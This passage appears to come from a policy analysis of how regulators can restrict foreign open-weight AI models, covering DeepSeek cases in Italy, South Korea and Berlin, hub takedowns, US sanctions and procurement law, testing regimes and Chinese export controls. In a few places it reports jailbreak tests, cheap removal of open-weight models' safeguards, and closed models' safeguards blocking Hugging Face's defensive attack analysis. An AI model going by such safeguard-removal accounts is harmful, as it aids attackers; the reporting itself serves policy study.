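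Hosting companies have a commercial reason to comply even where regulators have little legal power over them, because they sell to banks, hospitals and governments, which ask about compliance before they buy. If a European host owes Moonshot a share of its revenue, that money could also help a regulator collect a fine from Moonshot.

Blocking by internet providers is the least precise option. Connections to Hugging Face are encrypted, so a provider can generally see which site a person visits but not which page, and it can only block the whole hub or nothing. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, so blocking the site to stop one of them would be very hard to justify as proportionate.

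China's block on Hugging Face has not stopped developers there from getting models. The site has been inaccessible without special software since 2023, but they use ModelScope and a mirror site that passes on Hugging Face's files.

### DeepSeek in Italy

DeepSeek's chatbot app is the best test so far of what regulators can do through the services that carry a model. DeepSeek released the app worldwide on 15 January 2025. On 28 January, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, sent questions to the two companies behind it. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the companies replied the next day that European law did not apply to them, that they had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, and that they had removed the app from the Italian app stores.

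On 30 January the Garante found that the app had gone from both stores, but the website still worked and registered users could still log in. It concluded that the companies were plainly offering a service in Italy, and its order to stop processing Italians' data took effect as soon as they received it.

DeepSeek withdrew its app before the order, so Apple and Google did not have to decide whether to remove it. The order was addressed to DeepSeek and not to internet providers, so nobody blocked the website.

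DeepSeek apparently stayed available in Italy after the order. Italy's competition authority, AGCM, had opened a separate case about DeepSeek's failure to warn users that its answers could be wrong. In December 2025, more than ten months after the order, AGCM officials typed an Italian greeting into DeepSeek and got a reply (AGCM, 2025). DeepSeek has no offices outside China, but it attended a hearing, answered questions and offered commitments. It promised Italian-language warnings and a full Italian translation of its terms, which it would show to visitors with Italian IP addresses.

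AGCM (2026) announced that the permanent warnings were in place by April 2026. One Italian authority had forbidden DeepSeek to process Italians' data while another was negotiating better notices for its Italian users. DeepSeek cooperated with the second authority, whose request was easy to meet.

### DeepSeek in South Korea

DeepSeek named a Korean agent in February 2025 and then admitted to the country's privacy regulator that it had given too little thought to Korean privacy law when it launched worldwide, according to Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th*. It then agreed to suspend new downloads, and the app was removed from Korean app stores on the evening of 15 February.

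South Korea's suspension of DeepSeek app downloads didn't affect people who already had the app or used DeepSeek on a computer. Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025) cites an analysis that counted about 1.2 million DeepSeek smartphone users in the fourth week of January. An official could only advise them to delete the app or avoid typing in personal information.

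In April the regulator announced that DeepSeek had sent users' data and prompts abroad without permission, and recommended that the company delete the prompts it had passed to Volcano, a Chinese cloud business. DeepSeek also had no way of checking users' ages until it added one during the inspection, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). On 28 April the app returned to the stores with a revised privacy policy. According to Reuters' *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension* (2025), the regulator said DeepSeek was free to relaunch after following at least some of the recommendations.

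This is the most successful of the three cases. DeepSeek changed its service within about ten weeks. In *DeepSeek and the China data question*, Christakis links DeepSeek's cooperation to the regulator's record, which includes ordering companies to destroy AI models trained on unlawful data. But as in Italy, the app stores acted with the developer's agreement.

### DeepSeek in Berlin

Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, tried to act through the app stores against DeepSeek's wishes. On 6 May 2025 her office asked DeepSeek to withdraw its app from the German stores, stop sending data to China or meet the legal conditions for such transfers. DeepSeek didn't comply. The Edge Singapore (2025) reported that Kamp could have fined the company but chose not to because there was no way to enforce the fine in China.

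Instead, on 27 June, the commissioner sent Article 16 notices to the Irish companies that run the two stores, reporting the app as illegal content. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) had coordinated the step with three other German states and expected a prompt review. Apple and Google refused. In its *Jahresbericht 2025*, the authority announced that it would use the stores' internal complaint procedure under Article 20 and might then turn to an out-of-court dispute body under Article 21. Neither store appears to have removed the app since.

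The commissioner used a notice because it probably had no suitable order to give. The GDPR's powers apply to companies that handle the personal data in question, and the stores don't handle people's chats with DeepSeek.

The legal argument in the notice was also open to dispute. The commissioner objected to the "transfer" of data to China without the safeguards the GDPR requires for transfers. Christakis points out that DeepSeek collects the data directly from users, and that the European Data Protection Board's guidelines don't treat direct collection as a transfer. Christakis adds that DeepSeek still had to meet the GDPR's other requirements, including security. But if specialists disagree about whether the transfer rules apply, the illegality is hardly obvious without a detailed legal examination.

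Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* objects more broadly that such notices turn Apple and Google into something like judges of complicated privacy disputes. The same app could be illegal in one country and legal in another. The objection seems right, and a notice about a model's systemic risk would require even more of a hub than the Berlin notice required of Apple.

### What the regulators stopped

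| Country | Who withdrew the app | What continued | State of the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | DeepSeek, before the order | Website and existing accounts | Order still in force a year later |
| South Korea | DeepSeek, at the regulator's recommendation | Existing apps and use on computers | App back after about ten weeks, with changes |
| Germany | Nobody | Everything | Stores refused; authority planned a complaint |

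DeepSeek eventually appointed a GDPR representative in late May 2025, after the Greek authority took action. Christakis reports that DeepSeek's worldwide downloads rose by 960% during the months of greatest regulatory pressure.

None of these measures affected the weights. DeepSeek had published its R1 model under the MIT licence in January 2025, and the weights stayed on Hugging Face throughout. In this case the privacy regulators had no reason to object, since they were concerned about data going to China, and a company that runs R1 on its own servers sends none there.

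Withdrawing an app doesn't solve the problems that frontier rules address, because it doesn't change how the underlying model responds to malicious requests. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models on its own machines with 17 well-known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. The models complied with 94–100% of openly malicious requests, compared with 5–12% for the American models the center tested.

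In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions using a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee. The attacker may have used a private copy of the weights or DeepSeek's paid API, but probably didn't rely on a phone app.

### How far open weights spread

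Researchers can measure some of the spread of open weights because Hugging Face publishes download counts and people who upload a modified model usually name the one they started from. Most of the good figures stop in autumn 2025, before K3. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) collects several of them.

| Measure | Result | Date | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all Hugging Face downloads | Chinese developers 17.1%, US developers 15.8% | August 2024 to August 2025 | Download counts |
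| Most downloaded family of language models | Qwen, overtaking Meta's Llama | September 2025 | Cumulative download counts |
| New modified models built on Chinese ones | 63% | September 2025 | Uploads by origin of the base model |
| Modified versions of Alibaba's models | More than those of Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI combined | September 2025 | US government count of uploads |
| Modified versions of Qwen | More than 100,000 | April 2025 | Alibaba's own figure |
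| Use by American companies | Wide, but hard to track | April to November 2026 | Congressional document requests and briefings |

Download counts don't show how many people use a model. Automated systems inflate them by fetching the same files repeatedly, but a company can also download a model once and serve it to millions of people. The counts also miss copies from ModelScope or a colleague's hard drive. Meinhardt and colleagues accept that no source is complete.

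There is less evidence on American companies. The House Homeland Security Committee and a second House committee took documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also consulted AI developers and security executives. The inquiry established that prominent companies use Chinese models, but three companies are too few to estimate how many do nationally. The committees explain in their foreword that a better count is difficult because a company can download a model once, adapt and rename it, and build it into products that don't disclose its origin.

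### Removing one repository

Suppose an authority persuades Hugging Face to delete Moonshot's K3 repository one day after release. K3 takes about three and a half hours to download on a gigabit connection and about as long to upload again, so the first mirror could be online about seven hours after the original. Seven hosting companies offered the model on the first day, and anyone with a 2-terabyte drive could have kept a copy.

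How much deleting a model achieves depends mainly on whether people who try to download it afterwards can find another copy. Nobody seems to have measured this, so the numbers here are guesses. This estimate assumes that half of a model's first-year downloads come in the first month, spread evenly across it. It also assumes that half of those people can't find a mirror if the deletion happens on day one, but only a tenth can't if it happens after a month, when there are more mirrors.

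- After a day, about 98% of the year's downloads are still to come, and deletion prevents half of those, or about 49% of the year's total.
- After a month, half are still to come, and deletion prevents a tenth of those, or 5%.
- After a year, none of the first year's downloads remain to prevent, and deletion would only slightly reduce later ones.

If nine in ten latecomers found a mirror on day one, the 49% figure would fall to about 10%, so acting early helps much less if the mirrors are already up.

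By the end of a model's first year after release, modified versions matter more than mirrors. According to Christakis, a search for R1's name on Hugging Face about a year after its release returned more than 1,000 derivative models. Deleting the original would leave all of them in place, including any with weaker safeguards.

Leaked models offer some evidence of how well takedowns work. Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights as a torrent. Meta owned the model, had a plausible copyright claim and sent takedown requests to sites that carried copies, yet anyone who wanted the weights could still find them.

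How much an authority can achieve through carriers also depends heavily on the model's size. Most people who use K3's open version depend on a hosting company, and an authority could write to all seven companies in a morning. By contrast, Qwen3.8-27B takes up about 13.5 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte per weight, downloads in under two minutes on the same connection and fits on a good gaming graphics card. Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed models like this on home computers. After a day, there may be thousands of copies that no carrier controls.

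### When it is worth acting on a carrier

The case for acting on carriers is strongest for very large models, because the companies that can run one are few, easy to identify and, unlike Developer B, keen to keep their European customers. Removing the official copy also makes a model look risky to cautious businesses, the users most likely to obey the rules anyway.

The main weakness of takedowns is that the people who first stop using a model are often the ones an authority has least reason to worry about. A hospital that runs R1 on its own servers to keep patients' data out of China would probably stop using it if its supplier withdrew the model, while a criminal would look for a torrent.

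Takedowns can also make downloading riskier, because people who can no longer get the official files have to rely on copies from other people. The security company Protect AI found no vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's official R1 files on Hugging Face, but it did find modified versions that could run hidden code on the user's computer.

Gomes argues more generally that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative drives people to channels that nobody can audit. In a 2025 Gartner survey that Gomes cites, 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. That survey concerns office chatbots, and much of Gomes's other evidence concerns smuggled chips, so it doesn't directly show what happens after a hub deletes a model. The conclusion is still plausible, because copying weights is much easier than smuggling chips. Gomes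 also warns that restrictions fall hardest on poorer countries, which can't train such models themselves. If Hugging Face removed a model to satisfy EU regulators, users in Brazil would lose access too, unless the hub blocked only European visitors.

Carriers are much more useful for reaching some of the four test developers than others. Moonshot has the most to lose, because it depends on the app stores for new phone users and on large hosting companies for licence income. The best time to press its carriers is before it publishes a model's weights, when the AI Office's power over the app is also clearest.

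For Developer B, the threat of removal may achieve more than removal itself. Losing its page on the main hub would hurt B more than a fine it will never pay. The AI Office could ask B for its missing training summary and mention that it is considering a notice to Hugging Face, and B would probably write the summary. If B refused, the notice would have a weak legal basis, and Hugging Face might well decline it, as Apple and Google did in Berlin.

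Acting on the hub makes the most sense with Developer C, whose licence already excludes Europe. Hugging Face could refuse downloads from European addresses without affecting users elsewhere, and C would have little reason to object to the hub enforcing C's own terms. Some people would use a VPN to hide their location, but the block would stop casual downloads and support C's claim to have excluded Europe.

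Developer D releases its model by torrent instead of through a hub. Courts can order internet providers to block websites that list the torrent, but people can still share the link in a chat message. An authority could still act against a hosting company that sold access to D's model, and very few people could run a model the size of K3 without such a company.

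## Restricting foreign models through trade, security and procurement law

A government that can't fine Moonshot or get a hub to take K3 down can still tell its own companies and agencies not to use the model, because they are within its borders. American officials considered several ways of doing this in the weeks after K3's launch.

Most of the ideas for restricting Chinese models were a year old. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reported that in 2025 the administration had considered putting Chinese labs on a trade blacklist, making hosting companies liable for Chinese models and using supply-chain powers against them. Officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked all of these efforts, but some of those officials had left the government by the time K3 appeared. The proposals to use emergency economic powers and ban government use were new that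 summer.

| Measure | What it would forbid | Who would have to obey | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Supplying a listed developer with controlled American goods, software or technology without a licence | Exporters, including foreign companies that resell American items | Zhipu is on the list; DeepSeek and Moonshot are not, as far as is known |
| Emergency powers (IEEPA) | Payments, contracts and other dealings with the developer | Everyone under US jurisdiction | Not used against models, as far as is known |
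| Commerce supply-chain rule | Hosting certain models or sending data to Chinese APIs | American companies | Drafted in 2025 and dropped; not issued, as far as is known |
| Host liability order | Hosting a Chinese model without guaranteeing its security | American hosting companies | Considered in 2025; not issued, as far as is known |
| Procurement ban | Use in government systems, and perhaps by contractors | Federal agencies and their suppliers | Pentagon must remove DeepSeek; House chairmen want a wider ban |

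### The Entity List

The Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, limits what listed foreign organisations can buy from the United States, according to Tom's Hardware. Listing Moonshot would therefore restrict exports to the company, not downloads of its K3 model. A source told Axios that listing the Chinese labs would "effectively cut off U.S. access" to their models, but the Beijing company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, is already on the list. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, the American coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have still integrated Zhipu's models.

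A listing would still complicate business with Moonshot. An American cloud company might need a licence to send Moonshot unpublished engineering work, for instance to make K3 run faster on the cloud company's servers. Many companies' lawyers would also rather avoid a listed partner altogether.

In June 2026 a panel of US agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). After Moonshot released K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought some listings were almost certain, but four months later neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot appears to be on the list.

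Commerce has instead targeted computing power. On 16 November it issued a rule requiring data centres abroad that serve companies in China and some other countries to identify their end users (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Sales of chips to Malaysia, Thailand and three other countries also face extra licensing. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of getting advanced chips both directly and through clusters in Thailand. If he is right, the rule could make K3's successors harder to train, but it has no effect on K3 itself.

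### Sanctions and supply-chain rules

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets a president who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat forbid Americans to deal with particular foreign people or companies. Sanctions on Moonshot could bar Americans from paying it, signing contracts with it or using its API. People who wilfully violate sanctions can face up to 20 years in prison.

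The effect of sanctions on the open version would depend on its licence. K3's licence requires larger hosts to have an agreement with Moonshot. If sanctions made that agreement illegal, a large American host would have to drop K3 or sell it without permission and risk being sued by Moonshot. DeepSeek published V4 under the MIT licence, so a host can use the model without contacting or paying DeepSeek, and sanctions would restrict it much less.

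The government could argue that the weights are foreign property, which Americans may not use. The Treasury tried something similar in 2022, when it sanctioned both Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency payments, and the software that ran it. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the parts of the software that nobody could change or take down weren't property under IEEPA, because nobody could own or control them. Weights copied onto thousands of other people's computers look fairly similar, but a developer that claims copyright in them, as Moonshot's licence implies it does, has a stronger ownership claim than Tornado Cash's makers had.

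Commerce has a second set of powers over foreign information technology, under a 2019 executive order that relies on IEEPA. It can prohibit transactions in technology supplied by companies under the jurisdiction of a foreign adversary. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes two ways of using this power against Chinese models. Commerce could ban one company's products, as it did in 2024 with Kaspersky's antivirus software because Russian law could force Kaspersky to cooperate with the intelligence services. Or it could ban a whole category, as it did in 2025 with Chinese and Russian software and hardware for internet-connected cars.

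Neither precedent fits open weights very well. The Kaspersky ban worked partly because it cut off updates, without which antivirus software soon becomes useless, but K3 keeps working without anything further from Moonshot. The rule on cars mostly exempts open-source software, so Commerce would have to do the opposite for models. Still, a rule based on either precedent could bind American hosts directly, and most people who use the open K3 need a host.

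### Hosting companies and government buyers

The liability order that the White House considered in 2025 would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach. Customers currently bear most of the risk. Microsoft's documentation states that the models it doesn't sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and leaves safety evaluation to the customer. Few hosts would guarantee the security of a model they didn't train, so the order would probably have worked as a ban for most of them. It would also have needed a basis in a statute, because a president normally can't create new liability alone.

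Procurement rules are legally much safer, because a government can choose what it buys. The Atlantic Council opposes banning Chinese models in a commentary but accepts that federal agencies may refuse them. The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems. One of Axios' sources thought procurement rules, blacklisting threats and public pressure were "slower and more durable" than an outright ban.

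The effect of a procurement rule depends on how much of the supplier's business it covers. A narrow rule stops a contractor from using a Chinese model for its federal work. A broader 2018 law on Huawei and ZTE generally bars agencies from contracting with any company that uses the two firms' equipment as a substantial part of its systems, even if that use is unrelated to the federal contract. If Congress applied the same rule to Chinese AI models, a company like Airbnb would have to choose between using Alibaba's models and selling to federal agencies.

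### The House chairmen's report

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. The *Joint Investigation Report* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) also examined whether American open-weight models were a good enough alternative for companies.

The committees' report has five main findings. Chinese open-weight models are widely used, and their use is hard to track. Beijing has a strategy of making other countries dependent on them. Companies choose these models for their price, flexibility and near-frontier performance, which no American open-weight model matches. The committees also found that much of the apparent progress of Chinese labs comes from distilling American models, and that the risks are growing as the models improve.

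The three companies' answers show why the chairmen worry about tracking the use of Chinese models. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb told them that customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. Airbnb had paid no Chinese developer and had no agreement with one, so its spending would not reveal its use of Qwen. Anysphere built Composer 2, the flagship model in its Cursor product, on a Moonshot model, and the connection became public only after an independent developer noticed it.

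DoorDash's answers, by contrast, suggest less dependence on Chinese models. It had deployed 25 Chinese model families on a meaningful scale, and replacing one of them could take six months, but it said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Its position is much easier than that of the rural phone networks the chairmen compare it to, where Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment.

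The chairmen make 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists the main ones:

- an American initiative to build open-weight models;
- a standard for recording where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product;
- a bar on Chinese-developed models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure;
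- systematic evaluation of Chinese models.

The ban would also cover federal systems, with a narrow waiver process, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). None of these measures would stop Airbnb from using Qwen for customer support. The bill of materials may matter most in practice, because an agency can't enforce a ban on Chinese models if a contractor doesn't know one is inside a tool it bought. But the list is reliable only if the supplier is honest, and a heavily modified model can be hard to trace.

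### The exception for informational materials

An exception in IEEPA could block much of what officials suggested in July. The Berman amendment, which Congress passed in 1988 and widened in 1994, bars the president from using the act to regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials". The exception applies regardless of format, and the statute's examples include publications, films, photographs and CD-ROMs. Because Commerce's supply-chain powers rest on IEEPA, the exception limits them too.

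The closest cases concern TikTok. In 2020 the first Trump administration tried to use these powers to stop app stores from distributing the Chinese-owned video app and American companies from hosting it. Federal judges in Philadelphia and Washington blocked the restrictions, partly because they would indirectly stop Americans from exchanging videos and other informational materials. A ban on hosting K3 would also work through intermediaries, so a host challenging it would cite these rulings.

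Courts don't appear to have decided whether a language model counts as informational material. The company Legion Legaltech raised the question in a June 2026 lawsuit, after Commerce ordered the American developer Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Legion argued that the informational-materials exception protected the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the models and their outputs "arguably" informational materials.

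The government could reply that TikTok carried videos people made for others to watch, whereas weights are a tool that produces text when someone runs it. It could add that Commerce banned Kaspersky's antivirus software under the same statute, so the department evidently doesn't think all software is exempt. Its strongest reply seems to be that the exception protects information more clearly than the business around it, so the government could forbid contracts with Moonshot and use of its API even if it had to leave downloads alone. A court could go either way on the weight files, and a host that runs K3 under a contract with Moonshot falls somewhere between downloads and direct use of the API.

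The Berman amendment limits only what the president can do under IEEPA, so Congress could still restrict foreign models by statute. In 2024 it passed a separate law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to American app stores and hosting services, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a law in 2025 that would ban imports of AI technology from China. A law like that would still have to satisfy the First Amendment.

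### Published code as speech

Two cases from the 1990s are the basis for arguing that publishing software is speech. The State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley mathematics graduate student, that he needed an arms export licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states held that the licensing system violated the First Amendment, because it let officials block publication in advance with too few safeguards. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

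These rulings are weaker precedents than people often assume. The western court withdrew the Bernstein decision to rehear the case before more judges, but the government then relaxed its encryption rules and the rehearing never took place. The judges in Junger sent the case back to a lower court to consider the new rules. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

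The government would rely heavily on *Corley* and add that Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish source code, which people can read, unlike weights. Supporters of open models could answer that researchers study weights, and that the files on a hub also include documentation and readable code. The second argument might protect the documentation, but it would do little to protect the weights.

Moonshot probably can't claim First Amendment rights for what it publishes from Beijing, but an American who wants to download a Chinese model can argue that the First Amendment protects their right to receive it. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad, and it based the decision on the recipients' rights.

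Whether a restriction would survive in court would also depend on the government's reasons. The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law because the app collected data on about 170 million Americans, which China could have obtained. A company that runs K3 on its own servers sends no data to China, so the government would need another reason, such as security flaws in the code the model writes. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when a prompt mentioned topics sensitive to Beijing. The same article objects that Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions on Tiananmen Square and territorial disputes. If the government gave that as its reason, courts would probably treat the restriction as an attempt to suppress opinions and apply their strictest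 test.

### Technology that is already public

The export rules also generally exempt technology and software published for anyone to obtain. DeepSeek could therefore keep downloading American open-weight models from Hugging Face even if Commerce put it on the Entity List, and an American company that fine-tuned K3 and posted the result would usually need no licence.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled exports of the most advanced models' weights, but it did not cover published weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May.

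Commerce wrote the exception for published technology and could narrow it, as it already does for some published encryption software. But requiring a licence to publish weights would closely resemble the system Bernstein challenged, and it would fall on American developers, since Moonshot publishes from China. The exception doesn't prevent rules on what Americans may use. Harvard Law Review notes that the supply-chain order was designed for imports, which made it a poor basis for the order against Anthropic but makes it a much better fit for K3.

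### The argument over restrictions

Founders and companies objected to talk of a ban within a week of K3's launch. On 22 July the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies wrote that cutting startups off from foreign models would "function as a tax on intelligence". They cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. According to Just Security, OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined them. Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and other large companies made a similar case on 24 July, arguing that open models strengthen competition.

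The Atlantic Council adds practical objections. The government would have to decide how a ban applies to an American company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, to a Chinese model that an American startup has improved, and to a version of it hosted in Europe. The Atlantic Council would prefer the government to prosecute fraud and theft of trade secrets and to restrict access to chips. The commentary's author is a partner at a venture capital firm that invests in AI, and many of the letters' signatories save money by using these models or make money by running them. Those interests don't make their arguments wrong, and the question about improved models is serious because Anysphere sells an improved Chinese model.

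In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into its systems, Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker actions with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work. It instead ran Zhipu's open-weight GLM 5.2 on its own machines. Uren cites this as one reason not to ban models like GLM, along with their price and the control they give users. Lobbying continued into December, when the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

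Anthropic didn't sign the industry letter. In a blog post quoted by Just Security, it opposed a "blanket ban on open-weights models" but favoured measures to stop companies in authoritarian states from distilling American models, and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Just Security suspects that this would in effect remove Anthropic's main open competitors, and Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest. The House chairmen, who don't have that interest, also worry about distillation. They point to a September 2026 joint advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, which accused six leading Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to Bot Mutiny.

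Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build K3, which Moonshot denies. The researcher Nathan Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much influence on K3. Dean Ball, who leads strategic futures at OpenAI, doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance, even though OpenAI competes with Moonshot.

Just Security argues that a company with a complaint about distillation should go to the International Trade Commission, a US agency that can exclude infringing imports. That probably wouldn't work for downloads, because in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) a federal appeals court held that the commission's power covers physical goods, not digital files sent over the internet. An American lab would have to sue Moonshot in an ordinary court or persuade Congress to change the commission's powers.

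### Admitting models that pass a test

The Just Security article proposes letting any model into the American market, Chinese or not, if it passes tests for cyberattack, biological weapons and loss-of-control risks. Testing would continue after release, and a model that failed later could lose market access. The article compares this with China, where developers must already submit models to the internet regulator before offering them to the public, though mainly for checks on political content.

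Testers can work quickly. The British and American government institutes published a joint assessment of K3's hacking abilities on 23 July, a week after launch and four days before the weights came out. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises the results. In a simulated company network where full control took 32 steps, K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. On a test of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never achieved the most serious result, which the best closed models managed on about 20. Under a testing law, American hosts could have known before the weights came out whether they were allowed to offer K3.

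It is hard to decide where to set the pass mark. K3 would pass a rule that a model must not exceed the hacking ability of the best American models, but fail a rule that it must not be able to complete such an attack at all. The institutes measured what the American models could do with their safeguards switched off, whereas ordinary customers get them with safeguards on. An open-weight model's safeguards are easy to remove, however. The House report estimates that about $4,400 of work cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%.

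A sensible test would therefore examine open-weight models without safeguards and closed models with them. Above some level of ability, every open-weight model would fail, including American ones, while a closed model of equal ability could pass. That may be the right policy, since the risks differ, but it isn't the neutral treatment that testing seems to promise. Supporters of testing should say whether they would accept a limit on the ability of all open-weight models.

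*Test, Standardize, Restrict*, whose author worked on AI diplomacy at the State Department, supports testing for slightly different reasons. Published results would let hosts and buyers compare models, and would give a later supply-chain rule evidence that could survive a legal challenge. The Commerce Department already has a testing centre, and the article estimates that $60 million a year would pay for regular evaluations. Delays can also occur after testing. The centre tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the department for months.

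It is unclear whether the administration's framework for approving frontier models covers foreign ones. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the framework as de facto licensing and notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers, because the government had not released it. Under any version, American hosts and users would be the ones who had to comply with a failing grade on K3. Developer B, which only uploads weights, wouldn't have to do anything, and could do little to fix the problem if it wanted to.

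### The developer's own government

A developer's home state can reach it directly. When Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic on 12 June, Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so within days it withdrew both frontier models worldwide. No foreign regulator has come close to forcing such a withdrawal, which worked because Anthropic had never published the weights. The legal basis for the letter was doubtful, as Harvard Law Review explains, and the government later lifted the controls on Fable.

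China has been considering controls of its own. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, reported in July that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, both closed and open. The limits might apply only to future models. At a roundtable in May, legal experts had proposed a tiered system in which basic open-source tools would need only a simple filing, while developers could not release the most sensitive frontier models publicly, or could release them only in China.

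Beijing's reasons are partly the same as Washington's. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, describes a conflict between China's open-source strategy, which aims for wide use abroad, and its growing concern about what advanced models can do in cyberattacks. Uren doubts that the Chinese government will be comfortable for long with its companies releasing powerful models whose safeguards anyone can remove. Officials at the talks also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offence, which reflected a wish to keep valuable technology at home.

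On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or APIs. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

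K3 and DeepSeek V4 are already public, so the exemption should cover them. It is less clear whether it covers the first upload of a new restricted model. Moonshot could argue that publishing such a model is an open-source release and therefore exempt, but then the simplified licence would apply to almost nothing. The more natural reading is that the first upload needs a licence and later copies don't. If the final rules work that way, the Chinese government will be able to stop a release before the weights leave the lab, which is the only time stopping it is fully effective.

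If Beijing kept the weights of Moonshot's next model in China but allowed API access, Moonshot would have to serve foreigners through its app and API. That could indirectly help foreign regulators, who can act against an app or API much more easily than against copies of the weights.

China would use the controls for its own purposes, however. It might well refuse a licence for a model that is too good at hacking Chinese banks, but it has no reason to refuse one because Moonshot hasn't published a training summary for Europe. It could also approve a release that Washington considers dangerous. Foreign governments would get more from an agreement in which each side tests its own developers' models before release and shares the results. Just Security suggests inviting China to help build a neutral international testing agency. In September, the United States announced a dialogue with China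 on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), but neither is an agreement to withhold models.

Home-state control also depends on where the developer is. If Developer B works in Seoul, China's rules don't affect it, but South Korea can inspect its office and fine it. The AI Office could also ask the Korean ministry for help when the lab doesn't answer its letters. Labs can also move, though China has investigated startups that left the country, including the AI company Manus, and ordered the parties to undo Manus's $2 billion sale to Meta. Developer D, the anonymous group, has no known home state, so a regulator wouldn't know which government to ask.
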